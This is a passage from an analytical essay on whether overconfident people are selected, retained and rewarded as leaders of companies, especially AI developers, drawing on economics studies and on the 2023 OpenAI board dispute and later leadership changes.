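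The rankings were random in twelve rounds. In the other twelve, they depended on how well players solved puzzles or answered trivia questions about sports and current events. Nobody learned their rank until the end, so players had to bet on how good they thought they were. They also earned $1 each time they correctly forecast how many players would enter. The forecasts let Camerer and Lovallo distinguish players who entered because they expected few rivals from those who expected many but thought they would beat them.

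Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when rankings depended on skill, and the forecasts suggested that overconfidence was the main reason. People who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter entered most. They presumably thought they were good at trivia, but they forgot that the other volunteers thought so too. The founder of an AI company might make the same mistake by comparing a brilliant team with the average engineer rather than with the brilliant teams at rival companies.

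But the result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions contained only men. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill set the rankings. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse on the trivia quiz and sensibly stayed out. In a further experiment, where players added numbers, neither betting on skill nor volunteering made a difference to entry.

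Most founders of the leading AI companies are men, so the original sessions might still be the better comparison. But Moore and Healy's theory, described earlier, implies that people crowd into contests that feel easy and avoid ones that feel hard, and building a safe superintelligence is extremely hard. The laboratory evidence that founders overrate themselves against their rivals is therefore much weaker than the argument from honest mistakes, which doesn't depend on that evidence.

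### Promoting the person with the best results

Some leaders, such as Sundar Pichai at Google and Satya Nadella at Microsoft, rose through the ranks rather than founding their companies. In a 2008 model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, which Guenzel and Malmendier summarize, such promotions can favor overconfident people even when the board is doing its job well.

In the model, several managers compete to become chief executive. The board can see the results of their past projects, but not how able the managers are or how risky the projects were. Able managers get better results on average, so the board does best by promoting whoever has the best results. Some managers underestimate risk and therefore choose riskier projects. Because risky projects produce more of both the very worst and the very best results, these managers are more likely to have the best results and be promoted.

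Suppose nine calibrated managers each earn the company 10, and one overconfident manager earns it either 14 or 4 with equal odds. If the company promotes whoever earns the most, the overconfident manager has a 50 percent chance of promotion and each of the others has about a 6 percent chance, even though the overconfident manager earns only 9 on average.

The effect builds up over a career, and two promotions are enough to turn a group that was one-tenth overconfident into one that is almost entirely so. If many such groups each promote one person, about half of those promoted will be overconfident. If ten of them, five of each kind, then enter another contest with the same payoffs, a calibrated manager can win only if all five overconfident ones have a bad year, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

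A board can do better by averaging ten years of results before choosing from the original group. The overconfident manager then beats the others only about 17 percent of the time. But few boards wait that long, and in a fast-moving industry such as AI, the early results may come from a different kind of product.

The managers in this model underestimate how widely results can vary, which is closer to overprecision than to optimism about the average result. Guenzel and Malmendier add that any trait that leads people to take more risk would have the same effect. A board would be just as likely to promote a manager who understood the odds but liked to gamble. So if many of an industry's leaders are risk-takers, that doesn't prove their beliefs are wrong.

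The problem is worse when the bad outcome is rare. Suppose a manager at an AI company skips some safety testing and ships every product early. This earns 14 in 98 years out of 100 but causes an accident that costs 300 in each of the other two. The careless manager averages less than 8 a year, compared with 10 for a careful colleague, but has a 98 percent chance of looking better in any given year. Ten years of results would not help much, because about 82 percent of careless managers would get through them without an accident.

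### Hiring an overconfident person on purpose

A board might also know that a candidate is overconfident and want them for that reason. Simon Gervais, J. B. Heaton and Terrance Odean made this argument in 2011, and Guenzel and Malmendier outline it in their review. Chief executives depend so heavily on one company that they may turn down risks its shareholders would want to take, and a little overconfidence can offset this excess caution.

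For example, a project with an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 8 is worth 2 on average, but a cautious chief executive might refuse any project that seems worth less than 4. If they wrongly think the chance of success is 60 percent, the project seems worth exactly 4 and they go ahead, which makes shareholders better off on average. But a chief executive who mistakes every even chance for an 80 percent chance will also accept a project that gains 8 or loses 12, which is worth −2 on average. Gervais and colleagues found that moderate overconfidence was best for shareholders.

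They also found that chief executives themselves can gain from moderate overconfidence if they share in the extra value. An extension of the model predicts that overconfident people will gravitate toward fast-growing companies, which can offer pay that rises steeply with success. Such pay especially attracts people who overrate their ability to create value. AI companies grow quickly and pay heavily in shares, so if the prediction is right, they should attract a disproportionate number of overconfident people, even if no one intends to hire them.

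The level of overconfidence that is best for shareholders may not be best for everyone else, though. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while an AI disaster could also hurt people who own no shares. If most of the losses from the second project fell on outsiders, shareholders might be happy with the chief executive who accepts it.

Espitia's argument for hiring people who read too much into the evidence also implies that an underconfident employee is best when a calibrated one would respond too strongly to the evidence. A calibrated employee is best only if the gap between what the employer and employee want stays the same whatever the evidence shows.

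In one of Espitia's examples, a risk manager at a nuclear power plant agrees with the director about what to do when the danger is high but sees little need for precautions when it is low. Suppose the director wants 10 units of precaution in a dangerous situation and 4 in a safe one, while the manager wants 10 and 1. The two situations are equally common, and a warning signal identifies them correctly 80 percent of the time.

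When the signal is "safe", there is a 20 percent chance of danger, so the director wants 5.2 units of precaution. A calibrated manager provides 2.8, which is 2.4 too few. When the signal is "dangerous", the director wants 8.8 and the manager provides 8.2, which is 0.6 too few. A manager who believes the signal is right only 70 percent of the time would provide 3.7 and 7.3 units, which is 1.5 too few in each case. Espitia assumes that the harm from a shortfall rises with its square, so two medium shortfalls do less harm than a large one and a small one. The director therefore does better with a manager who underestimates the signal's accuracy.

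An AI company has a similar problem if the people who check its models are eager to release them whenever the tests come back clean. If the company is more cautious than its reviewers, it would want reviewers who put too little faith in a clean test. A chief executive who is more eager to release than anyone else at the company has no reason to choose such reviewers. Espitia finds that in some cases the best available employee would respond so weakly to evidence that the employer should decide alone.

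These theories show that a sensible company might want an overconfident employee. But the nuclear example shows that it might equally want an underconfident one, which seems more likely in safety work.

### Whom boards actually appoint

Chief executives seem to be optimistic. In psychological surveys by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri, which Guenzel and Malmendier cite, chief executives were substantially more optimistic than the general public and than chief financial officers. More than a third of the financial officers thought their chief executives were more optimistic about all aspects of life. The surveys don't show whether optimism helped these people get the job or the job made them optimistic.

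Li and Tong, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, studied 1,063 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1992 and 2010, including both the managers who were promoted and those who could have been. They used a version of the option-based measure, counting executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept their stock options unexercised after the share price had risen to about double the exercise price.

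By this test, 35 percent of chief executives were overconfident, compared with 23 percent of other senior managers. The most useful comparison is within companies. Where an overconfident chief executive retired, 49.5 percent of the senior managers in line for the job were overconfident, but 60.3 percent of those who got it were. Li and Tong got similar results when they judged successors only by what they did before their promotion, so the job's power and higher pay probably don't explain the difference.

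The preference for overconfident managers disappeared when the board had fired an overconfident chief executive. About 43 percent of the available managers were overconfident, compared with about 40 percent of those promoted, a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders were also less likely than insiders to be overconfident. Among people who took over from a retiring chief executive, 39 percent of insiders and 19 percent of outsiders were overconfident.

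Li and Tong also found that overconfidence was more common in industries that spend heavily on research and development. Among companies with a retiring chief executive, 34 percent of senior managers in these industries were overconfident, compared with 25 percent in other industries. Among the retiring chief executives, the shares were 45 percent and 34 percent, respectively. Li and Tong conclude that innovative companies favor overconfident people because such people suit risky projects. If so, AI developers are likely to favor them too.

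However, rising share prices could also explain these patterns. All the executives at a company hold options on the same shares, so if the share price triples, even fairly cautious executives can look overconfident until they cash in their options. In Li and Tong's data, companies with overconfident chief executives had higher stock returns and faster sales growth. Innovative companies could easily score higher on overconfidence just because their shares did well, and a successor could resemble a predecessor for the same reason. This fits with the earlier finding by Bayat and colleagues that executives who counted as overconfident at one company often did not at another. The comparison between candidates at the same company is less affected by this problem, so it deserves more weight than the comparison between industries.

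Boards' motives are harder to observe. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) also uses an option-based measure and finds that companies promoting from within tend to pick the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were more likely to become CEO where directors were entrenched (hard to replace) or busy with other commitments. The paper suggests that such boards may confuse luck with skill. If hiring overconfident leaders were usually a deliberate and wise choice, attentive boards would probably do it at least as often. The pattern therefore looks more like Goel and Thakor's accidental promotions than a deliberate plan, although an attentive board in an unusually innovative industry might still have good reasons to choose an overconfident leader.

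In three of the six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), people who overrated themselves also gained higher standing in their groups, both in brief encounters and in groups that lasted longer. Some of this work was experimental, which makes it less likely that existing high status caused the overconfidence. However, the studies concern overplacement, not the overestimation that the option-based measure captures. They also didn't examine how boards choose chief executives, who have long records that a board can check.

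Even so, impressions matter in real appointments. Steven Kaplan and Morten Sørensen studied assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for top jobs. Guenzel and Malmendier report that, in this study, interpersonal skills helped candidates get hired, while success as chief executive depended more on the ability to get things done. An overconfident chief executive is also much more likely to appoint an overconfident finance chief, so hiring one overconfident leader can lead to hiring others.

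### Being right about scaling

Starting an AI company seems to have almost required believing that the technology would work. During the 2010s, many researchers doubted that making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power would be enough to produce general abilities. OpenAI bet heavily that it would. Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier worked at OpenAI on measuring how predictably language models improve with scale. Building such models takes billions of dollars, which is hard to raise without believing they will work.

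This was selection for optimism about capability, but the optimists turned out to be largely right, as AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics shows. Suppose the idea had, in hindsight, an 80 percent chance of working, the typical researcher put it at 30 percent, and investors backed only people who put it above 60 percent. Those founders would have been more optimistic than their colleagues and also more accurate. Selecting for optimism favors people with higher estimates, who may be more or less accurate than their colleagues depending on the true probability.

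One success doesn't prove that the founders were well calibrated, and we hear less from people who were equally sure of other approaches that failed. But the founders did get regular feedback, because each larger model was a test of their belief. If the improvements had stopped, customers and investors would have noticed within a year or two.

Safety beliefs don't get tested in this way. One leader might think the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and another might think it is 5 percent. Five years without a catastrophe are 95 percent likely if the first is right and 77 percent likely if the second is. Someone who started out thinking both equally likely to be right should then be about 55 percent confident in the first. Both leaders might have built excellent products and raised equally large sums in that time. Smaller accidents and safety tests provide more evidence, but investors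 can check a sales figure much more easily than an estimate of the chance of losing control of a future model.

Leaders might still naturally treat their success with scaling as proof of good judgment about safety. Someone who heard for years that large models would never work, and then watched them work, might well discount the next group of critics.

### Founders who were worried

The founding example also seems to imply that people who start AI companies will think AI is fairly safe, but Musk and Amodei plainly don't. Amodei's 25 percent estimate of disaster is well above the 10 percent limit for founders in the example.

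Founders who worry about AI ask whether their own company would lower the risk, so someone who thinks disaster is 50 percent likely can still decide to start one. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, which doesn't hold here. But people who overestimate how much their company would lower the risk may still be more likely to found one.

In the previous section's example, a newcomer raised the overall risk from 20 to 22.5 percent, although it was twice as careful as its rivals. Suppose that twenty people are considering founding that company, and each estimates how much it would change the overall risk. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and they go ahead only if they think the company would reduce the risk. About 31 percent of them would go ahead, and at least one almost certainly would. On average, those who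 went ahead would believe they were cutting the risk by about 3 points, but they would actually be adding 2.5.

These people are selected for a belief about their own company and need not be optimistic about AI. A board or an investor who checked only whether founders took the dangers seriously would therefore screen out none of them. If the newcomer did reduce the risk, the same process would do little harm, because most of the people who went ahead would be right to do so. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

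Anyone planning a safer alternative to today's AI companies should ask how many people with the same worry and similar ability have considered starting one and decided that another competitor would make things worse.

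## Do optimistic leaders keep their jobs?

Optimists are more likely to be appointed chief executive, but this would matter less if boards reliably removed leaders whose optimism did harm. Researchers test whether boards do so by studying forced turnover, in which the board removes a chief executive, as opposed to retirement or a voluntary exit.

### Too cautious or too confident

*CEO optimism and forced turnover* (Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues, 2011) starts from the same idea as Gervais and colleagues, that moderate optimism is best for shareholders. A board that acts for shareholders should therefore dismiss very cautious and very optimistic chief executives more often than moderately optimistic ones.

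They found strong support for this prediction. Their sample covered 3,352 chief executives between 1992 and 2006, according to Li and Tong, and their option-based measure classed 34.1 percent of them as overconfident. Guenzel and Malmendier report that moderate optimists were the least likely to be dismissed, both in simple comparisons of tenure and in statistical models of dismissal risk.

The result for very optimistic leaders is probably more reliable than the result for cautious ones. The option-based measure can classify leaders as optimistic because their company's share price rose, and boards seldom fire someone whose shares have just doubled. That should make very optimistic leaders appear less likely to be dismissed than they are, yet boards still dismissed them more often than moderates. The same problem could exaggerate the result for cautious leaders. When a company's shares do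 badly, its chief executive has no very profitable options to hold on to, so may be classified as cautious, and is also more likely to be dismissed.

Even a large difference in dismissal rates would leave many very optimistic leaders in place. Suppose that a third of chief executives are very optimistic and that boards fire 4 percent of them each year, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After ten years, 66 percent of the very optimistic group and 82 percent of the others would not have been fired. Very optimistic people would still make up 29 percent of those who kept their jobs, down from 33 percent at the start.

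The pattern also seems to depend on the board. Li and Tong note that Campbell and colleagues found the pattern only in companies with good corporate governance. Boards with entrenched or busy directors, which are more likely to appoint overconfident leaders, may therefore also be less likely to remove them. However, Li and Tong also cite a 2013 study in which Choi and colleagues looked beyond the United States and found that overconfident chief executives were likely to lose their jobs whatever the quality of governance.

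### When directors make the same mistake

A board that shares its chief executive's bias might see nothing to correct. This is a worry for AI developers, whose directors may have joined because they believed in the technology. But Guenzel and Malmendier found almost no direct research on boards that share this bias, and described the existing evidence as "at best, indirect proxies".

One such proxy is political belief. A 2014 study by Lee and colleagues found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor stock returns if they shared the political beliefs of the people monitoring them. Guenzel and Malmendier warn that the study's statistical method doesn't allow such a direct reading.

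There is better evidence that boards misjudge performance. Research by Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan suggests that boards blame chief executives for downturns that hit the whole industry. Boards might have good reason, since hard times may reveal more about a leader's ability. But if they are confusing bad luck with bad management, they may also give leaders too much credit in a boom. An AI company's directors could then take fast-growing revenue as proof of their chief executive's judgment, when demand for AI was increasing revenue across the industry.

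A divided board can also keep a leader whom every director considers bad. In a 2020 model by Jason Donaldson and colleagues, some directors prefer a weak chief executive now because it improves their chances of later appointing someone who shares their views. On an AI company's board, directors who want faster releases and directors who want more safety work could block each other's candidates, and the incumbent would stay.

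### OpenAI fires Sam Altman

The best-documented dismissal at an AI developer is OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Several participants described it under oath in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The case is an unusual test of the theory because OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, not shareholders. Tasha McCauley, then a director, testified that the organization had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

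On November 16, four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The journalist Hayden Field (2026) reconstructs the events from trial exhibits in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its ability to do its job (quoted in The Verge, 2026).

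Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the four directors, had written the board a 52-page memo about Altman, drawing on material from Murati. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed the memo described a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, another of the four, testified to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

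Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews, but this doesn't mean the directors fired Altman for being too optimistic about safety. Toner said the board was not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She said the board was concerned about his leadership, and that his relationships with investors made those concerns worse. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

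Beliefs about AI were still part of the background. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for safety were about to rise. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Even if she described their views accurately, a director could think Altman estimated the odds of disaster correctly and still not want him in charge of AGI, because a board can't supervise someone it doesn't trust to tell it the truth.

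Within two days, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch who had publicly called for slower AI development. His appointment is the best evidence that the directors wanted a less optimistic leader, or at least a less hurried one. But they also needed a replacement quickly. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and by then Murati was trying to help Altman return.

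### Why his critics wanted him back

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, took Altman's side and offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman was back less than five days after his dismissal (Hindustan Times, *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*), and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

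Campbell had nevertheless signed a letter calling for Altman's return. According to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms, she said she signed only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety.

Murati's name came first on the staff letter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her. She testified that she still wanted him to stay because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, signed too. He said he was trying to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

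Signing makes sense even for an employee who agreed with the board. Suppose she values an intact OpenAI without Altman at 10, OpenAI with Altman at 7, and a mass move to Microsoft at 2. If she thinks OpenAI has only a 20 percent chance of staying intact without him, holding out is worth 3.6 on average, so she prefers his return. She would side with the board only if she put that chance above 62.5 percent. Each new signature makes the company look less likely to survive without Altman, which gives employees who are still hesitating more reason to sign.

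So the 750 people who signed didn't necessarily trust Altman or share his outlook. Some did support him warmly, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return. Employees with a financial stake in OpenAI also stood to lose money if it collapsed. Some may have disliked the idea of slowing down under Shear, but in the passages of the letter that Field quotes, the signers object to how the board fired Altman and replaced Murati, not to the pace of research. Loyalty, money and fear of collapse explain Altman's return at least as well as a preference for optimists does.

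### The lawsuit that sought his removal

Musk's lawsuit was another attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders, and he also asked for $150 billion in damages. In May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

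Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the jurors found any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. Musk said he would appeal.

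All of those dates came before the board fired Altman, so the jurors didn't have to decide whether the directors were right about him, and their verdict didn't settle whether he had been honest. The verdict let him keep his job, and he was still running OpenAI in November 2026, when another famous chief executive lost his job and got it back.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days

Nvidia makes chips and is not mainly an AI developer, but its case shows more directly how a leader's optimism might protect him. According to Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026. Five days later, the chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring him back, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to do so. The article also reports that an open letter calling for his return had gathered more than 100,000 digital signatures.

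Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's "candor" and ability to lead, and that senior government officials had given it input on national security. The board had also seen Nvidia's shares fall sharply while Musk, major investors and President Trump backed Huang's return. The shares rose about 34 percent on the day the board reinstated him, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

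Huang's optimism had nothing to do with why he left, but it may have helped him return. Nolan calls him one of the AI industry's most influential boosters and says some investors feared that Nvidia's support for other AI companies could weaken without him. A more cautious successor might have cut that support, so people whose companies depended on it had a reason to prefer Huang. But he had also led Nvidia for 33 years and made it the dominant AI chipmaker, which would be reason enough for most investors to want him back, whatever he believed about AI.

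### Leaders who did not come back

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the change to a restructuring that followed model delays and several high-profile departures. Hassabis said the change would let him focus on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including his work on curing disease, according to Digital Journal's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Alphabet abolished the separate post of chief executive and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, answers directly to Sundar Pichai.

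Hassabis's exit could count for or against the idea that optimists last longer. He had spent his career pursuing AGI and still left the job, but he was less optimistic than Altman about how soon it would come. The delays and departures are a simpler explanation than his views on AGI, and if his account is complete, nobody pushed him out.

Kyle Vogt is a clearer case of an optimist losing his position. He co-founded the self-driving car company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and was quickly expanding its driverless taxi service. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Vogt resigned in November.

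Vogt's company had injured someone in public, and regulators had stopped its cars. OpenAI's directors had a memo and a vague statement, and they were accusing a leader whose products were succeeding. A board that wants to remove someone for underestimating a future catastrophe will usually be more like OpenAI's, because the evidence that would convince staff and investors doesn't exist until something goes wrong.

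Leaders who do leave an AI company often go on to run another. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after his co-founders rejected his bid for control, and started xAI five years later. Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022, co-founded Inflection AI and took over Microsoft AI in 2024. Murati left OpenAI and founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. If OpenAI's directors had refused to reinstate Altman in 2023, he would probably have kept building AI at Microsoft with many of the same people, and the nonprofit's board would have had no say over their work.

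## Do optimistic leaders get better results?

Investors and employees might keep backing optimistic leaders because optimists run companies better. Economists have proposed several reasons this could be true, and studies of listed companies offer some support, especially on innovation. But these studies mostly measure gains to shareholders, and an AI company could do well for its shareholders while endangering other people.

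### How conviction can help

Suppose an engineer must spend the next year on one of two designs, only one of which can work. She earns a bonus only if the chief executive launches her design and it succeeds, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. If the chief executive is 60 percent sure of the first design and has a 60 percent chance of launching it, working on that design gives her a 30 percent chance of a bonus. If both figures are 90 percent, her chance rises to 45 percent. She then has more reason to work hard, although nobody has new evidence about which design is better.

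This is a simplified version of the model in Van den Steen's *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2001). Rotemberg and Saloner had similarly argued in *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (2000) that if employees are paid for ideas only when the company uses them, a chief executive biased toward certain projects can give employees a stronger incentive to innovate.

A leader's conviction discourages people who disagree. A colleague who is 80 percent sure of the second design has a 32 percent chance of a bonus under the less certain chief executive, who launches that design 40 percent of the time. Under the more certain one, her best chance is 18 percent, and to get it she must work on the first design, which she doesn't believe in. She would probably rather join a company whose leader agrees with her. Van den Steen shows that this sorting makes conviction more profitable,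 because it motivates the people who stay.

Conviction can also help people work together. Sony's Blu-ray discs could succeed only if its engineers, retailers and content producers all committed to the format, but each group had reason to hold back until it knew the format would last. *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2012) uses Sony as an example of how a resolute leader can help such groups coordinate.

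In their model, a leader announces a plan based on a first impression of the facts. Staff act on the plan and on what they know themselves, and then the leader sees new evidence and makes the final decision. If staff expect a change of course, each of them tries to guess the new direction, and their work ends up poorly coordinated. A leader who trusts the first impression too much is less likely to change course, so staff stick more closely to the plan, but the final decision fits the facts less well.

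A calibrated leader can't get the same benefit by signing a contract to stick to the plan. Once staff had acted on the plan, the leader and the board would both gain by canceling any penalty for changing course, and staff would expect them to.

In the basic version of the model, a little stubbornness always helps and too much hurts, but the gain can be tiny. If the leader's first impression, each employee's information and the later evidence are equally reliable, the model's formulas imply that the ideal leader overrates the precision of the first impression by 12.5 percent. This cuts the organization's losses by only about 0.2 percent compared with a calibrated leader. A leader who overrates it by more than about 27 percent does worse than a calibrated one, and a leader who never changes course has losses 36 percent higher than a calibrated one. More stubbornness helps when coordination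 matters more, but a board would still have to judge carefully how much is useful.

Persisting with a failing product can be expensive. Airbus executives long maintained that demand for the A380, the company's largest passenger jet, would rise sharply. According to Guenzel and Malmendier, the plane cost $25 billion and never turned a profit, and shareholders gained $1.9 billion on the day in 2019 when Airbus said it would stop making it. Overconfidence is only one possible explanation for such persistence. Leaders may also stick with a bad policy to protect their reputations, and the World Economic Forum's *The curse of overconfidence* argues that overconfidence makes this tendency worse.

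The useful trait in the Bolton model is a form of overprecision, and ordinary optimism doesn't have the same effect. If a leader always expects too much, staff can allow for that when they guess the final decision, so coordination barely changes and the organization ends up with a worse plan. A leader who was certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2028 might rally staff around a plan, and so might one who was certain it would arrive in 2040.

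Overconfidence might also offset excessive caution, as in the model by Gervais and colleagues described earlier, or win commitments from people outside the company. In *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, Phua, Tham and Wei (2018) studied suppliers that get at least 10 percent of their revenue from one customer. In a typical year, 7.2 percent of the companies in their sample gained such a supplier, and having an overconfident chief executive raised the chance by 1.2 percentage points. Suppliers seemed to respond to the chief executive's option holdings, not to confident words in the media. In *Can Being Overconfident Make You a Better Leader?* (2018), a study of 1,921 American companies, the same researchers report that overconfident leaders' employees were less likely to leave and kept more of their retirement savings in company stock.

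Rising share prices could partly explain these results, as they could Li and Tong's. Phua and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies with themselves over time and adjusting for booms in each industry. But a hit product at one company could still both attract suppliers and persuade its chief executive to hold on to options.

### Patents, mergers and recoveries

The best evidence that optimistic leaders get better results comes from research on innovation. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation. These companies also got more patents, and more citations to those patents, for the same research spending, but only in innovative industries.

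Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe found much the same in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), which covers 290 large companies from 1980 to 1994. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35 percent increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was larger in more competitive industries. AI is innovative and competitive, so if these patterns carry over, AI developers should benefit more than most companies from overconfident leaders.

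It is less clear that the extra patents made the companies richer. In a 2010 draft, Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets. This suggests that overconfidence did no obvious damage, but it doesn't show a benefit. They did find that overconfident leaders in innovative industries were better at turning growth opportunities into company value, and that their companies' share returns were more volatile.

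Overconfident leaders do worse at buying other companies. Malmendier and Tate found in 2008 that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher for overconfident chief executives than for others. When they announced one, their company's shares fell by 0.9 percent on average, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives. But overconfident leaders may do better than others during waves of acquisitions, as *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues.

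Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that overconfident leaders do worse at acquisitions than at innovation because they overestimate how well they can control a wider domain. An AI developer has to invent more capable models, which resembles the innovation in these studies, but it also has to keep them under control. That may be more like absorbing another company, which overconfident leaders tend to do badly.

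Whether an overconfident leader helps a company in trouble seems to depend on whether that leader was in charge when the trouble began. In *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023) studied 240 cases from 1992 to 2016 in which an American company's performance had collapsed. In the 173 cases where the chief executive stayed, companies with overconfident leaders recovered less well. The researchers argue that such leaders blame bad luck and keep the failed strategy. In the 67 cases where the chief executive was replaced, companies recovered better under overconfident successors, who had no earlier decisions to defend. Founders who still run their AI companies, such as Altman and Amodei, would be in the first group if their strategies failed.

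But these results are shaky. Among leaders who stayed, an increase of one standard deviation in the option-based measure was associated with a return on equity about 5 percentage points lower, but no clear difference in the company's market value relative to its book value. A measure based on press articles showed the opposite pattern. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.03, so they can hardly be measuring the same trait. For successors, Kowalzick and colleagues had to use only the press measure. Some of those articles appeared more than a year after the appointment, and journalists may describe a new leader as confident because the company is already recovering.

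According to Knowledge at Wharton, Mark Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that companies with overconfident leaders were also about 25 percent more likely to face a securities class action, in which shareholders claim that a company misled them. Some of the difference could come from volatile share prices, since shareholders have little reason to sue unless the price falls. But the difference shrank after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules increased oversight of American executives, which suggests that some of the lawsuits were avoidable.

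The evidence on people who work for themselves is more discouraging. In 2019 David de Meza and colleagues published a study of British employees who later started businesses. Those who had been more optimistic than average while employed later earned about 30 percent less from their businesses than those who had been less optimistic. A likely reason is that optimists are more willing to leave a decent job for a mediocre business idea. Most of these businesses were small, so the result may not apply to people who can raise billions of dollars.

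### Judging leaders by the winners

Boards may also choose optimists for companies that were going to do well anyway. If innovative companies tend to appoint overconfident chief executives, overconfidence will be associated with more patents even if those chief executives contribute nothing. Hirshleifer and colleagues tested this by leaving out chief executives who had been at their companies only a short time, and overconfidence still predicted innovation. That makes recent hiring decisions a less likely explanation. But successful research could still be causing the apparent overconfidence, as a hit product could in the supplier study.

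Galasso and Simcoe compared companies before and after a new leader arrived, so fixed differences between companies can't explain their result. The result could still reflect boards that decided to pursue a new technology and then looked for someone bold to lead the work.

The option-based measure may also group together different kinds of people. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs are not all cocky and overconfident* describes a six-year study of 106 American chief executives. Those with high self-regard paid attention to their competitors and took calculated risks, while those with an inflated view of themselves pursued grandiose strategies with little thought for whether these suited the market. Averaging the two groups could make the second look better than it is.

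Survivorship bias is a bigger problem when people draw lessons from famous founders. Suppose 50 companies split their money between two technologies and each make a profit of 5. Another 50 bet everything on one technology, and each has a 40 percent chance of making 10 and a 60 percent chance of making nothing. The second group averages only about 4, and the 30 or so companies that make nothing will probably close. But about 20 make 10, so anyone who studies the most profitable companies will find that every leader bet everything on one technology.

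Van den Steen proves a more general version of this result. Even when strong conviction is bad for profits on average, the best and the worst companies in a large market will almost certainly both have leaders with strong convictions. He suggests that founders such as Steve Jobs and Bill Gates may have believed in their plans more strongly than the odds justified and turned out to be right. The illusion that conviction improves results is stronger where the future is harder to predict, so it would be especially strong in AI.

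The AI companies that bet early on large models are even weaker evidence, because they all bet on the same idea. In the example with 100 companies, each bet could succeed or fail separately. But if large models had disappointed, most of the leading AI companies would have failed together, so the success of five companies should count as closer to one correct guess than to five.

People with equally strong convictions pursued other approaches to AI. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people write facts and rules by hand, and he worked on it for most of the next four decades. He was at least as committed to his approach as the founders of OpenAI were to theirs, but he is much less famous.

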